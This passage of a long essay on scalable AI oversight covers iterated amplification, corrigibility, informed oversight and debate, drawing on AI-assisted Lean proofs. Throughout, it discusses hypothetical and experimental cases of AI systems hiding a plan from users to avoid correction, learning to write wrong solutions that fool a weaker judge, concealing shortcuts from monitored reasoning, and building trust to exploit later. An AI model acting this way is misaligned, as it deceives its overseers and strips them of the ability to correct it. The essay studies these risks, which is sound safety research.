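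But the November team had a lot of help with the part that Wentworth considers hardest. The agents took their largest divisions from the 59 milestones, and mathematicians had known for three decades that this route led to a proof. A team looking for the first proof of an open conjecture has no such list, and may spend months on a milestone that turns out to be false or useless.

### The checker, the copies and the training

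Because Lean checks proofs exactly, the agents could build on theorems they hadn't examined, regardless of who had proved them or how. If each of the 29,500 theorems in the September proof had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an undetected error, the chance that all of them were sound would be less than one in a trillion.

Checking can also help with discovery. Anthropic reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results, because Claude can test its hypotheses on partial proofs, much as it might run a numerical simulation. This partly makes up for a checker's inability to evaluate a half-finished idea.

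Using many copies clearly sped up the work. The November team was about nine times as fast as the September one, although it also had a newer model and a head start from the earlier lemmas. The copies' contribution to the Riemann proof, which Alpöge describes as a partnership between himself and Claude, is harder to judge. His part was to choose the direction, which is close to what H is supposed to do. But Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who had prepared for this problem since he was a student, and H is meant to be an ordinary person.

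Reinforcement learning probably mattered a great deal. AI companies now train their models partly on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. This partly resembles expert iteration, since the model learns to reach quickly what it first reached by thinking for a long time. But the marks come from outside the model, as the result of a game of Go does.

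Human judgement still has a role in training. Axiom Math trains its own mathematical models, and Mehta reports that one of its Lean experts initially taught the agents a human sense of taste. The company's chief executive, Carina Hong, says they have since picked up taste on their own. If so, a model can go beyond its human teacher in taste too, but these agents had a checker that showed which of their choices worked.

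To measure what each ingredient contributed, researchers would have to repeat one of these projects with a model trained only to imitate people, or without a checker. So far, the mathematical results resemble AlphaGo Zero more than iterated amplification, because they came from combining long search and training with a measure of success that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Research without a proof checker

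AI safety research has no exact checker, because no program can verify that a research proposal is a good idea. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of proposals and asked which was better. The right answer was the one experienced researchers preferred after they had discussed their disagreements and left out pairs they weren't confident about. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with these answers 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

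With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent could easily be off by five points or more. The model scored 48 per cent at its lowest thinking setting and 60 at its highest. That is mildly encouraging for amplification, since amplification provides extra thinking.

*TASTE* grades models against researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. A low score might mean that the model has poor judgement or, in principle, that the researchers do, and only the results of the research could show which. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too. If people's opinions are the only measure, training can bring a model closer to those opinions, but nobody can tell from the score whether its judgement has become better than theirs.

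### A test with the checker held back

After 2026, it is no longer reasonable to doubt that AI can find strategies the best human experts have missed. It is less clear how far this ability extends. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

This raises the standard that iterated amplification has to meet. Christiano wants aligned AI to be competitive with AI trained in other ways, and in mathematics that now means matching a system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An amplified system that used Lean might do so, but it would rely on the same external check as its competitors, so its success would be little evidence of how well it could handle transit systems.

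Mathematics could still provide a good test if researchers kept the checker out of the training. They could have a team like the one that split up the Langlands–Tunnell theorem work on problems that a single copy can't solve, with the agents accepting or rejecting one another's work using only their own judgement. A new model would learn from the work the team accepted, and copies of that model would form the next team. After every round, the researchers would run the proofs through Lean without showing the agents the results. If each team solved problems that the last one couldn't, amplified judgement would be improving without outside correction. If the teams accepted more and more proofs that Lean rejected, their errors would be building up faster than they could repair them.

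## Does the system stay aligned when nobody in it understands the strategy?

The proof checker Lean can show that a team of agents has started accepting false proofs. No such checker exists for a plan to run a city's transport or secure a computer network. Such a plan might do what its makers promised and also something its users would never have agreed to, even if everyone who worked on it meant well. The risk is greatest when none of them understood the whole plan.

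### The man in the room

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English, shut in a room with a huge book of instructions. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the book's instructions for those symbols and passes out replies that make sense to Chinese speakers. Searle argued that since the man doesn't understand Chinese, a computer that follows such instructions doesn't either.

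In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man can't. But then the man doesn't control what the room says in Chinese. If somebody passes in a note asking what he wants for dinner, the instructions determine the answer, and he may order a dish he hates.

Yudkowsky thinks an agent's good intentions apply to what it understands. If a group understands something that none of its members do, the members' intentions have no obvious way to govern how the group uses it. When he asked Christiano what the tree of workers would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with no idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

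Suppose one worker finds out which of a company's accounts nobody has looked at for a year, a second works out the largest payment that wouldn't trigger a review, and a third writes a program that makes payments at regular intervals. An honest auditor might ask the first two questions, and any payroll department needs a program like the third worker's. But somebody with all three results could use them to rob the company. Yudkowsky points out that it wouldn't help much to let the workers break the rules when their consciences told them to, because they can't tell whether their own piece serves a good or bad purpose.

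Even three clerks can carry out a strategy that none of them understands, so the system doesn't have to be superhuman. Large companies also use knowledge that no single employee has. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that companies misbehave only moderately because their executives understand fairly well what is going on. The person at the top of Christiano's tree might have a similar overview, unless the strategy depends on an idea that takes more than a day to understand.

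### Where a bad goal would come from

Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's point, writing in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." His argument for safety is that misalignment comes from optimization pressure, meaning some process that searches for whatever best serves a goal the user doesn't share. In the robbery example, those three jobs are unlikely to come together by accident, so something was probably searching for a way to get the money out. Christiano wants to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing one, and repeat.

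One commenter objected that there is obviously pressure to be unaligned, since even human employees don't always do what their employers want. Christiano answered that he had only said that removing the pressure was his goal. He also thought employees were a poor comparison, because evolution shaped them to pursue their own interests. But his workers are copies of a person, or models trained to imitate one, so they may share some of those interests.

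He listed three pressures he was still struggling with. The workers might deliberately use methods they can't align, to keep up with competitors. A worker might sometimes start pursuing a harmful plan, either at random or in particular situations. And some ideas might spread through the group just because they are good at spreading. Suppose one note in a million contains a phrase that makes people 10 per cent more likely to copy the note. After about 145 rounds of copying, half of the notes will contain the phrase.

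In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano shows how well-meaning workers could introduce a harmful search by asking two reasonable questions. They first ask what the user wants, and write a description of the user's values. Then they ask which behaviour is best according to that description. Suppose the description is slightly wrong and gives plan A a score of 100. If the user found out about plan A, they would correct the description, and the system would switch to plan B, which scores only 70 on the uncorrected description. Hiding plan A from the user therefore scores 30 points more on the uncorrected description, which makes it the best behaviour by that measure.

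A system that did this would not be *corrigible*, meaning disposed to help its operators stay informed, in control and able to correct it. Christiano would have the workers ask what they should do given that the description is only their best guess. Somebody answering that question has a reason to check with the user. Similarly, workers who ask for the fastest way to make the user toast should also ask about its drawbacks. But he doesn't think they could avoid every such trap just by being sensible. They would need to know what kinds of optimization make a system incorrigible, which he calls an important open problem.

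So it is fair to object that Christiano has described a goal and not a result. His reply is still better than hoping that good parts will make a good whole, because he tells people what to look for. The trap with the two questions could also catch a system of ordinary ability, but its user would have a reasonable chance of discovering plan A. A system much better than people at hiding things could make correction almost impossible.

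### Zhu's dilemma

Zhu raises the same worry with the example of uploading a human mind. If solving the problem takes a year of reasoning in which each step builds on earlier ones, and no worker follows all of it, the reasoning runs on what he calls a "virtual machine" made of people. Nobody knows how to make such a machine safe, so the workers must either leave the problem unsolved or risk a catastrophe.

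Dividing the work into weeks, as Christiano suggested, might avoid this, because each scientist would have time to understand what the others had found and judge it. Workers who see only a tiny part of the problem couldn't do that, which is awkward for Christiano because the tiny inputs are meant to protect them from manipulation.

Christiano also questioned whether reasoning that no single worker follows has to be unsafe. Suppose the workers adopt a theory they don't understand because it predicts well, and the theory contains an optimizer with its own aims. To do harm, the optimizer has to think about how to subvert the system. If the workers can divide up the task of understanding those thoughts, they can catch it. Checking the theory may also require search, but only the kinds that the optimizer uses to understand the world. Christiano expects these to be easier than the search that produced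 the theory, so the workers wouldn't need endless checks on their checks.

This is a good answer if people can split up the job of recognising a harmful thought. Spotting a plot may well be easier than working out how to upload a brain. But if the plot depends on the same unfamiliar ideas as the solution, the workers may understand it no better than they understand the solution.

Wei Dai asked why the workers' instructions shouldn't be run on a computer if they are so detailed that people follow them like "human transistors". Christiano replied that the instructions might describe a method that works but is far too slow, and that iterated amplification could turn it into something fast enough to compete. So the system could be safe even if the workers didn't understand the strategy, as long as somebody understood the instructions as a whole.

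Vaniver was less reassured. If the workers only have to carry out their duties faithfully, their good intentions stop mattering, and everything depends on the strategy for combining their work. Vaniver thought making this strategy safe seemed as hard as the original alignment problem. People can at least examine a strategy they wrote in advance, but if the system has to find its own, as the defender of iterated amplification says it will, nobody will have examined it when the work begins.

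The workers can refuse the task only if somebody notices the danger, and refusing becomes costly once a rival goes ahead.

The dilemma concerns work that one competent scientist could do in a year, so it doesn't assume a superhuman system. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem have probably come closest to Zhu's virtual machine. But they had a known route and a proof checker, so their success is little evidence of whether a similar group would be safe while designing brain uploads.

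### X and only X

Suppose you ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. You can run the program on a thousand scrambled cubes, count its moves and reward the AI for lowering the count. Yudkowsky imagines that the program also uses the computer's memory in a way that sends out mobile-phone signals. It still solves every cube, so it gets the same score.

Yudkowsky calls this the "X and only X" problem. X is solving the cube, which is easy to test. You want a program optimized for X and only X, with no hidden extra such as the phone signals, but no simple test can establish that. A careless team can reward its AI for X and start training right away, while a careful team has to solve a new problem first. He thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to the development of a safe AI.

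The problem is worse when people don't recognise the strategy. If the program used a familiar method, a programmer could check what each line was for, and odd memory activity would stand out. If the method is entirely new, the programmer may not know what half the lines are for, and the ones that send the signals will look no stranger than the rest. So if a defender relies on the system to find strategies that nobody could have conceived, anything hidden in those strategies also becomes harder to notice.

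Yudkowsky was interested in Christiano's work largely because exact imitation would avoid this problem. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no others. Yudkowsky would still consider the copy fairly safe if its only difference were an IQ five points lower. But if all we know is that people can't tell the copy from the original, it could contain any flaw that people can't detect.

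Perfect copying would make only the distillation step safe. If the amplified group produces a harmful plan that none of its members recognise as harmful, a perfect copy will produce it too. Christiano doesn't expect the copies to be perfect. He hopes that a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's thinking could detect anything extra hidden in the model, and that developers could find the situations where a model is most likely to behave badly.

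Zhu suggested training an AI to do only what its overseer would approve of. Nobody would approve of the phone signals, so the AI would try hard to avoid them. But Zhu thought most of the difficulty would then be in making sure the AI had this property and not just something close to it.

Steven Byrnes doubts that iterated amplification would work well but still sees promise in approval-directed agents. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he points out that a real person can't review the billions of plans an AI might consider, so the AI needs a learned model of that person. Suppose the AI is inventing new nanotechnology and thinks of exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. The model can't predict whether the person would approve, because the person has no idea what the phrase means.

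One commenter replied that the AI also started without this concept and must have built it from others, so it might be able to explain the concept in terms the person understands. This seems plausible for a single new idea, but less so for a strategy that depends on hundreds of them.

These problems can arise without general superhuman ability. For the cube program, the AI only has to be better at hiding signals in code than people are at finding them. For the nanotechnology, it only has to know some concepts that its overseer lacks. Iterated amplification has an advantage over ordinary training here if people can follow the steps it takes to reach its results, but it loses much of that advantage once they no longer can.

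### A ravine or a balance beam

Christiano's main reason for optimism is that an amplified system might stay corrigible even if nobody had given it exactly the right values. In *Corrigibility*, first posted in 2017, he considers an AI with a slightly distorted version of its overseer's values. This AI will want its successors to have the same distorted values, and each generation may distort them further. A corrigible AI instead wants its successors to share the overseer's values. Even if it knows these only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would like it to know them better.

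Christiano compares a corrigible system to somebody walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to the side does no harm, and an AI that needs exactly the right values to somebody on a balance beam. He thinks small errors are tolerable during amplification too, because a corrigible group will try to notice and correct any drift in its values unless the drift is large enough to destroy its corrigibility. Some of what the group needs to know is also quite simple. An AI doesn't need a detailed theory of human values to predict that people don't want it to lie to them, or that they want it to turn off when they press the off button.

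Wei Dai wasn't convinced that corrigibility is so simple. When he tries to be helpful in this way, he builds a model of the user, works out what the request means, and balances it against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. He can't fully explain how he does any of this, so he expected much of it to be lost when people split up the work, as a translator's feel for French would be. The system might then take requests too literally without realising it. For example, if a user asked it to make some money, it might secretly hack into the user's bank because it doesn't know that the user would object.

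Christiano replied that this would be incompetent but not necessarily incorrigible. It would be incorrigible if the system kept the hack secret because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He wants to find a small core of reasoning that never optimizes against the user and gets better at understanding people as it is amplified. He also said he had no simple definition of corrigibility.

This reply defends only a weak form of the claim that the system is aligned, because Christiano's definition allows an aligned system to make a terrible mistake. In his example, a system notices that an action tends to produce good results but can't find out why. The action might look good on paper because it kills people, and the system's data may not reveal this. A well-meaning human assistant with the same data could make the same mistake. Christiano leaves such cases out of the alignment problem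 and doesn't think they are especially serious compared with other mistakes an AI might make. But somebody deciding whether to use a strategy that nobody understands has to worry about both bad intentions and honest mistakes.

Wei Dai's doubts apply most strongly before a system becomes superhuman, when it may be powerful enough to cause damage but still understand people badly, while Yudkowsky's apply more strongly as the system improves. He compares corrigibility to believing that 51 is a prime number. Somebody could in principle build a very intelligent AI that never gave up this belief, but it would be hard, because 3 × 17 = 51 and almost any improvement in the AI's reasoning would tend to expose the error. He thinks deferring to people is similarly unnatural, and that an AI will find more reasons not to defer as it gets better at working out how to achieve things.

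Christiano wants corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons in the first place, so he doesn't expect the AI to reconsider it one day, as it might a false belief that 51 is prime. He also wants an overseer at least nearly as smart as each new model to guide its training. He suggests that training a corrigible AI may be more like breeding animals to be docile, and he thinks there is a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with known methods. Neither analogy is strong evidence, because nobody has bred a superhuman or built an AI that permanently believes 51 is prime.

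*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* questions whether developers can get an AI into the ravine by testing it and fixing what goes wrong. It compares them to engineers who are building a new kind of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. The engineers can fix every leak they find and still not know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They would need a theory of how storms and wear affect ships, and AI developers have no equivalent theory. A nearly corrigible AI would want to help the developers, but it might not know how it would behave in new conditions either. For example, it might have a desire that it has never acted on or even noticed, because it has no realistic way to satisfy it yet.

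A strategy that nobody had conceived of could make new things possible, and the system would then have created conditions in which its developers couldn't have tested it. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* concludes that developers who rely on testing and fixing are almost certain to fail. But this estimate comes from imagining flaws that could pass every test, and the post acknowledges that someone looking for such flaws may overestimate how likely they are.

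Experiments could replace some of these guesses. Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that essentially nobody had tested the idea, and that he knew of no benchmarks or training runs for it. For iterated amplification, researchers would also have to test whether a group of corrigible models stays corrigible when it works out a plan that none of its members could understand alone.

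## Can people check a strategy they could not have invented?

A plan that no person could have thought of might still be safe to use if people can check it. Checking is often much easier than inventing. Suppose you want two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633. If you try dividing by each prime number in turn, you will find the answer, 89 × 97, on the 24th attempt. If somebody tells you the answer, you can confirm it with a single multiplication. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* is motivated by the same idea, that verifying a solution is easier than finding one.

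### What makes a solution easy to check

It is easy to check that 89 and 97 are the factors of 8,633 because the answer contains all the evidence needed. So does a formal proof, which is why mathematicians could confirm a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day if they were given one. For a city's transport plan, people can check that the budget adds up and that the trains fit through the tunnels, but whether the plan is good depends on where everyone will live and work in thirty years. Judging that requires a forecast, which may be as hard as making the plan. Checkers also tend to look for problems they have already thought of, and a plan no human could have invented may fail in ways they would not anticipate.

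Large computer programs are somewhere in between. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI writes a big change to a program and another looks for mistakes in it. The second AI says that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function to show that it doesn't. The second objects to one step, which relies on a library of existing code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version. A person can settle the argument by looking up which version is installed, without reading the program.

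In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing their work directly. Reviewers wanted an AI's help with some records of that work because the records were long, but nothing in them was too hard for a person to understand. The Riemann proof, a year later, is at least a partial exception, since people trust it because a computer checked it. When no such checker exists, the overseer needs another way to find out what the system knows.

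### Asking the system for its reasons

In iterated amplification, the overseer is supposed to be more capable than the model it trains, but that may not be enough. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent that chooses an action and receives a score from its overseer. Pursuing the highest score will lead the agent to the best action only if the score estimates the action's real value as well as the agent itself could. An overseer can be smarter than the agent and still fail to provide such a score. For example, an agent rewarded for original paintings might copy an obscure one. The overseer may be a much better artist, but it lacks the agent's information about where the picture came from.

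Christiano uses the term *informed oversight* for the task of finding out everything the agent knows about how good its action is. The overseer can question the agent about its reasons, and might also examine its internal calculations and the data it learned from. Seeing the same data as the agent isn't enough. For example, an agent that defends a computer network may have learned to recognise an attack in traffic that looks harmless to an overseer who sees every byte of it.

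The overseer doesn't have to understand everything about how the agent works. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. He thinks it probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though it finds the line far more easily than a person could by hand. He was skeptical of the suggestion that overseers should accept only actions they understand, because any real action has many consequences that we understand and many that we don't. Overseers would therefore have no fully understood actions to choose from.

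Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses Christiano's idea of adding a bonus to the agent's score for how informative its explanation is. This fails when a good explanation would lower the overseer's score for the action by more than the bonus. Suppose an action scores 80 if the overseer doesn't understand it and 30 if they do, and a full explanation earns a bonus of 20. The agent gets 80 points if it doesn't explain the action and only 50 if it does. A bonus of more than 50 would fix this case, but to fix every case, the developers would have to know in advance the most an agent could gain by withholding an explanation. A very large bonus would also favour easily explained actions over good ones.

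Training could also make an agent's explanations less honest. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 30 of every 100 tasks and mentions it in its written reasoning in 20 of them. If developers penalise every shortcut they read about, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. It might still take 30 and mention only five. The developers would then see 75% fewer shortcuts, even though the number they missed had risen from 10 to 25.

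This makes informed oversight harder. A model's reasoning may be a useful guide to what the model is doing until someone starts scoring the reasoning, and an overseer who asks for reasons and then acts on them can easily end up scoring them.

Hubinger thinks relying on a model's written reasoning would work in general only by luck. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says he would rather use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and train models to report their real intentions. A more capable model can get better at behaving well whenever it suspects a test, but he sees no clear reason why it should also get better at not thinking about the test while it does so.

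### Knowing whatever the system knows

We need a way to say what a system knows, even if it can't talk, before we can say when an overseer is informed enough. *Towards formalizing universality* considers every reasonable way to attribute beliefs to a computation. If a program outputs 1 when given the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime, we can say the program knows that 113,327 is prime. We might also watch a chess program's moves, assume it is trying to win, and infer that it thinks a pawn is worth three moves.

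Christiano then defines what it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another. Write 𝔼¹ for the overseer's expectations, 𝔼² for the expectations we attribute to the AI, and 𝔼 for our own. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the AI's, from our point of view, if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every quantity X that has a limited range and every reasonably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever we find out about what the two of them believe, we go with the overseer. Suppose an AI has designed a railway and X is the number of breakdowns in its first year. The overseer expects 10 and the AI expects 40. If the overseer dominates the AI, we still expect 10 after hearing both figures. If the AI's figure would make us raise our estimate to 20, we think that the AI knows something about breakdowns that the overseer has missed.

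An overseer *epistemically dominates* an AI if the overseer's answers dominate the AI's beliefs under every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to the AI. No single overseer could do this for every possible AI, since somebody could always build a more sophisticated AI. Christiano therefore lets the overseer become more powerful as the AI does. A method of building overseers has *ascription universality* if, for any given computation, it can produce an overseer that epistemically dominates it, ideally one only slightly more powerful than the computation.

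One of his examples is an AI that proposes a design for a computer with a hidden backdoor, which an attacker could use to take over the machine. If the backdoor will work, an overseer that epistemically dominates the AI will know about it. The overseer might not have been able to design the computer, but the AI can't use its knowledge of the design against the overseer.

Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH, the ideal tree, has this property. In each round, the overseer has to reward the new model for doing what is really best. If the model has information about a consequence that the overseer can't see, training may favour a model that exploits this gap, and copies of that model will then help oversee the next one. An overseer that has all the model's information can prevent this, even if the model finds the strategy first.

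Christiano is most worried about opaque methods, which work without anyone understanding why. Suppose an AI makes predictions by simulating a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about what they will do, but only in the form of atoms. The overseer has to find a rule that connects the atoms to the people. Christiano suggests searching for the rule that best explains what the overseer already knows about Alice and Bob. He hopes this won't be much harder than finding the simulation was, though he calls this part of his discussion speculative.

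A perfect record on predictions people can check does not show that such a method is right about the ones they can't. Suppose it has made 1,000 checkable predictions, and all of them were right. This record fits equally well with the theory that the method is always right and the theory that it is right whenever people can check. If we thought at the start that the first was nine times as likely as the second, we should still think so after the 1,000 checks. When a commenter raised a similar worry, Christiano replied that the second possibility would probably be catastrophic only if the method was actively trying to push things off course. But a method that was trying to earn our trust and exploit it later would also have a perfect record, so the overseer has to find out what is going on inside it.

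Another weakness of the definition is that it depends on whose point of view we take. Workers who see only tiny inputs lose much of what an ordinary person knows, so an overseer built from them can't dominate from an ordinary person's point of view, though it might from the point of view of somebody who knows less. Christiano compares this to showing that you would expect an AI to do good if you didn't know much chemistry. He thinks you should be fairly happy with that result, even though the AI might cause a disaster that any chemist could have predicted. He regards the dependence on a point of view as a flaw and hopes somebody will find a better definition.

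### Searching until the evaluator is fooled

Even if we trust an overseer's opinion of any particular plan, we shouldn't necessarily trust its opinion of the highest-scoring plan from a very large search. Suppose one plan in a billion would fool the overseer into giving it full marks. Someone who submits ten plans has almost no chance of including one. A search through ten billion plans will find about ten, and if no other plan gets full marks, the search will select one of them even if nobody intends to fool the overseer.

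Christiano acknowledges the problem in *Towards formalizing universality*. He responds by applying the definition to the whole process, including the search, so that the overseer also knows whatever the search has found out about the overseer. This requirement is much harder to meet, because a strong search may find weaknesses the overseer doesn't know it has.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) watched a model find such weaknesses during training. They trained one Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of readings in which it accepted the answer. On its own, the judge solved about two-thirds of the problems. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

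At first, the model solved more problems. Then its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising, as it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. Without the correct answers, the developers would have seen only the rising rewards.

In a second version, the same model also played a critic that argued each solution was wrong and received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6 per cent without the critic to 74.7 per cent with it, which closed about 45 per cent of the gap to the 77.3 per cent reached when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak. Developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training, so this stability is more useful to them than the two extra percentage points.

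But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's shorter account of the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that it used bold and capital letters and claimed that the solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate and accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which may also have kept it from explaining subtle mistakes. They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws in its judgement unless something in the training counteracts this.

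In iterated amplification, the overseer acts as the judge and is supposed to improve with every round. That should help, because Kenton and colleagues found that solvers fooled a weaker judge sooner. An extra round of debate made up for the weaker judge, but this may only work up to a point. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate was better than hearing from one adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. If a strategy is so far beyond the people checking it that they can't follow the objections either, an opposing debater may not help them much.

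### One false step in a million

A critic can't help if it doesn't know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they tested debate by having people argue about physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. The judges were supposed to reach a verdict by following the argument down to a step they could understand.

Debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers stopped most of them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it uses the word. Its opponent can then question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. With people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate had to answer the questions. But Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that they had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*,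 in which a false conclusion rests on a great many steps and nobody can find the wrong one.

The number 8,633 provides a small example. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to show that it is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a factor no greater than its square root, which here is just under 93. The debater therefore makes three claims:

- No number from 2 to 31 divides 8,633.
- No number from 32 to 61 divides it.
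- No number from 62 to 92 divides it.

If all three claims were true, 8,633 would be prime, but the last one is false. When an opponent challenges it, the debater splits the range it covers into smaller ones, and so on. Of the 91 possible divisors, only 89 divides 8,633, so somebody who tries ten at random has an 11 per cent chance of finding it.

With a number this small, the opponent can try all 91. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors are far too hard to find by known methods. A quick test can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors. So both debaters know that the dishonest argument has a false step, but neither can point to it.

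Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest argument only has to explain why the quick test works and so looks much simpler. The physics questions were more troubling because, as far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer to any of these questions. They saw no obvious way to tell such an argument from an honest one.

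To defend a false answer, a debater can pick a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and otherwise has about an even chance of being true, then say that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. One of those two statements has to be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which. In a version that uses formal logic, splitting both statements again in the same way gives four statements. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are 1,048,576 statements, and still only one is false. If a judge checks 1,000 of them, the chance of finding it is about one in a thousand.

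Some long arguments are easier to check. If an argument's conclusion fails only when at least 1 per cent of its steps are wrong, a judge who picks 300 steps at random from a failed argument will find a wrong one at least 95 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument if it is short enough to search or if its conclusion would survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

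Judges can't reject every long and fragile argument, since an honest debater may have nothing else to offer. An expert who knows the answer from experience may need hundreds of steps to justify it in a way a beginner can follow. A dishonest critic can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Checking steps does little to settle the dispute, because the judge would find every step right in an honest argument and nearly every step right in a dishonest one.

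The gap between the expert's reasons and the beginner's may be even wider for an AI. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument that is short in a form an AI could judge can be impossibly long in a form a person could judge. If, for example, the length of the human version were the cube of the length of the AI's version, an argument that takes the AI 1,000 steps would take a billion steps in the human version.

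This undermines much of the support that complexity theory seemed to give debate. The 2018 theorem about debate and PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step. If the debaters' computing power is limited, Barnes and Christiano think we can trust only conclusions about problems in a class called MA, roughly those for which a debater can write out the whole argument and a judge can check it quickly using random choices. That still covers arguments too long for a person to read alone, but not arguments too large for anyone ever to write down.

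Iterated amplification has the same problem. Barnes explained in the comments that its equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting up a question that includes sub-questions the model can't answer. A tree of sub-questions that splits the question badly and reaches a wrong answer can look the same as one that splits it well and reaches the right answer, unless somebody unpacks the whole tree. The trained model is meant to make that unnecessary. Defenders say the system will find its own way to do a task, but people may not be able to tell from the steps it gives whether it has.

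### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover–estimator debate* so that an honest AI can beat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other AI, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses one claim to examine further and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge. At each stage, the prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it was right about the direction, and loses points if it was wrong.

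Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, only one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which one. The estimator gives each smaller claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the estimate will be off by about 1 point. To win more, the prover would have to know something about where the flaw is, and by assumption it doesn't.

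The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of levels in the argument and ρ a measure of how fragile it is. If an honest prover has a suitable argument, its expected score is at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever the estimator does. For any prover at all, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's expected score to at most

(share of its answers that are right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that the estimator can make as small as it likes by using more computing power. A prover that lies half the time can therefore expect only about half of what an honest one can, and the estimator doesn't need vastly more computing power than the prover to ensure this.

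The measure of fragility, ρ, limits how much the probability of error can grow from one level to the next. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the larger claim has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 40 of 60 studies do, ten of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 essential steps is much more fragile. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and no two go wrong together, the argument is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

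Fragility also increases the amount of training needed, because the developers must run roughly ρᵈ debates before honesty makes a noticeable difference to the score. With three levels, that is 64 debates for an argument like the one about the drug and a million for the argument with 100 essential steps.

If all the prover's arguments are too fragile, it will lose even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer. Mathematical claims tend to be fragile, so they suggest that debaters could use computer-checked proofs for those and this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. But a strategy that nobody could have invented might well depend on many exact steps outside mathematics, and neither method would help with that.

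The theorem also requires that the honest prover can answer every smaller claim in its argument and that people judge the final claims correctly. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for *q* smaller claims at each step, which is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten. The result holds on average over many questions, so a judge could still get a particular one wrong. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to build it, because the procedure it uses has to consult the right answers at every step. Developers who need a debate don't have those answers, so they have to hope that training finds an estimator that is just as good.

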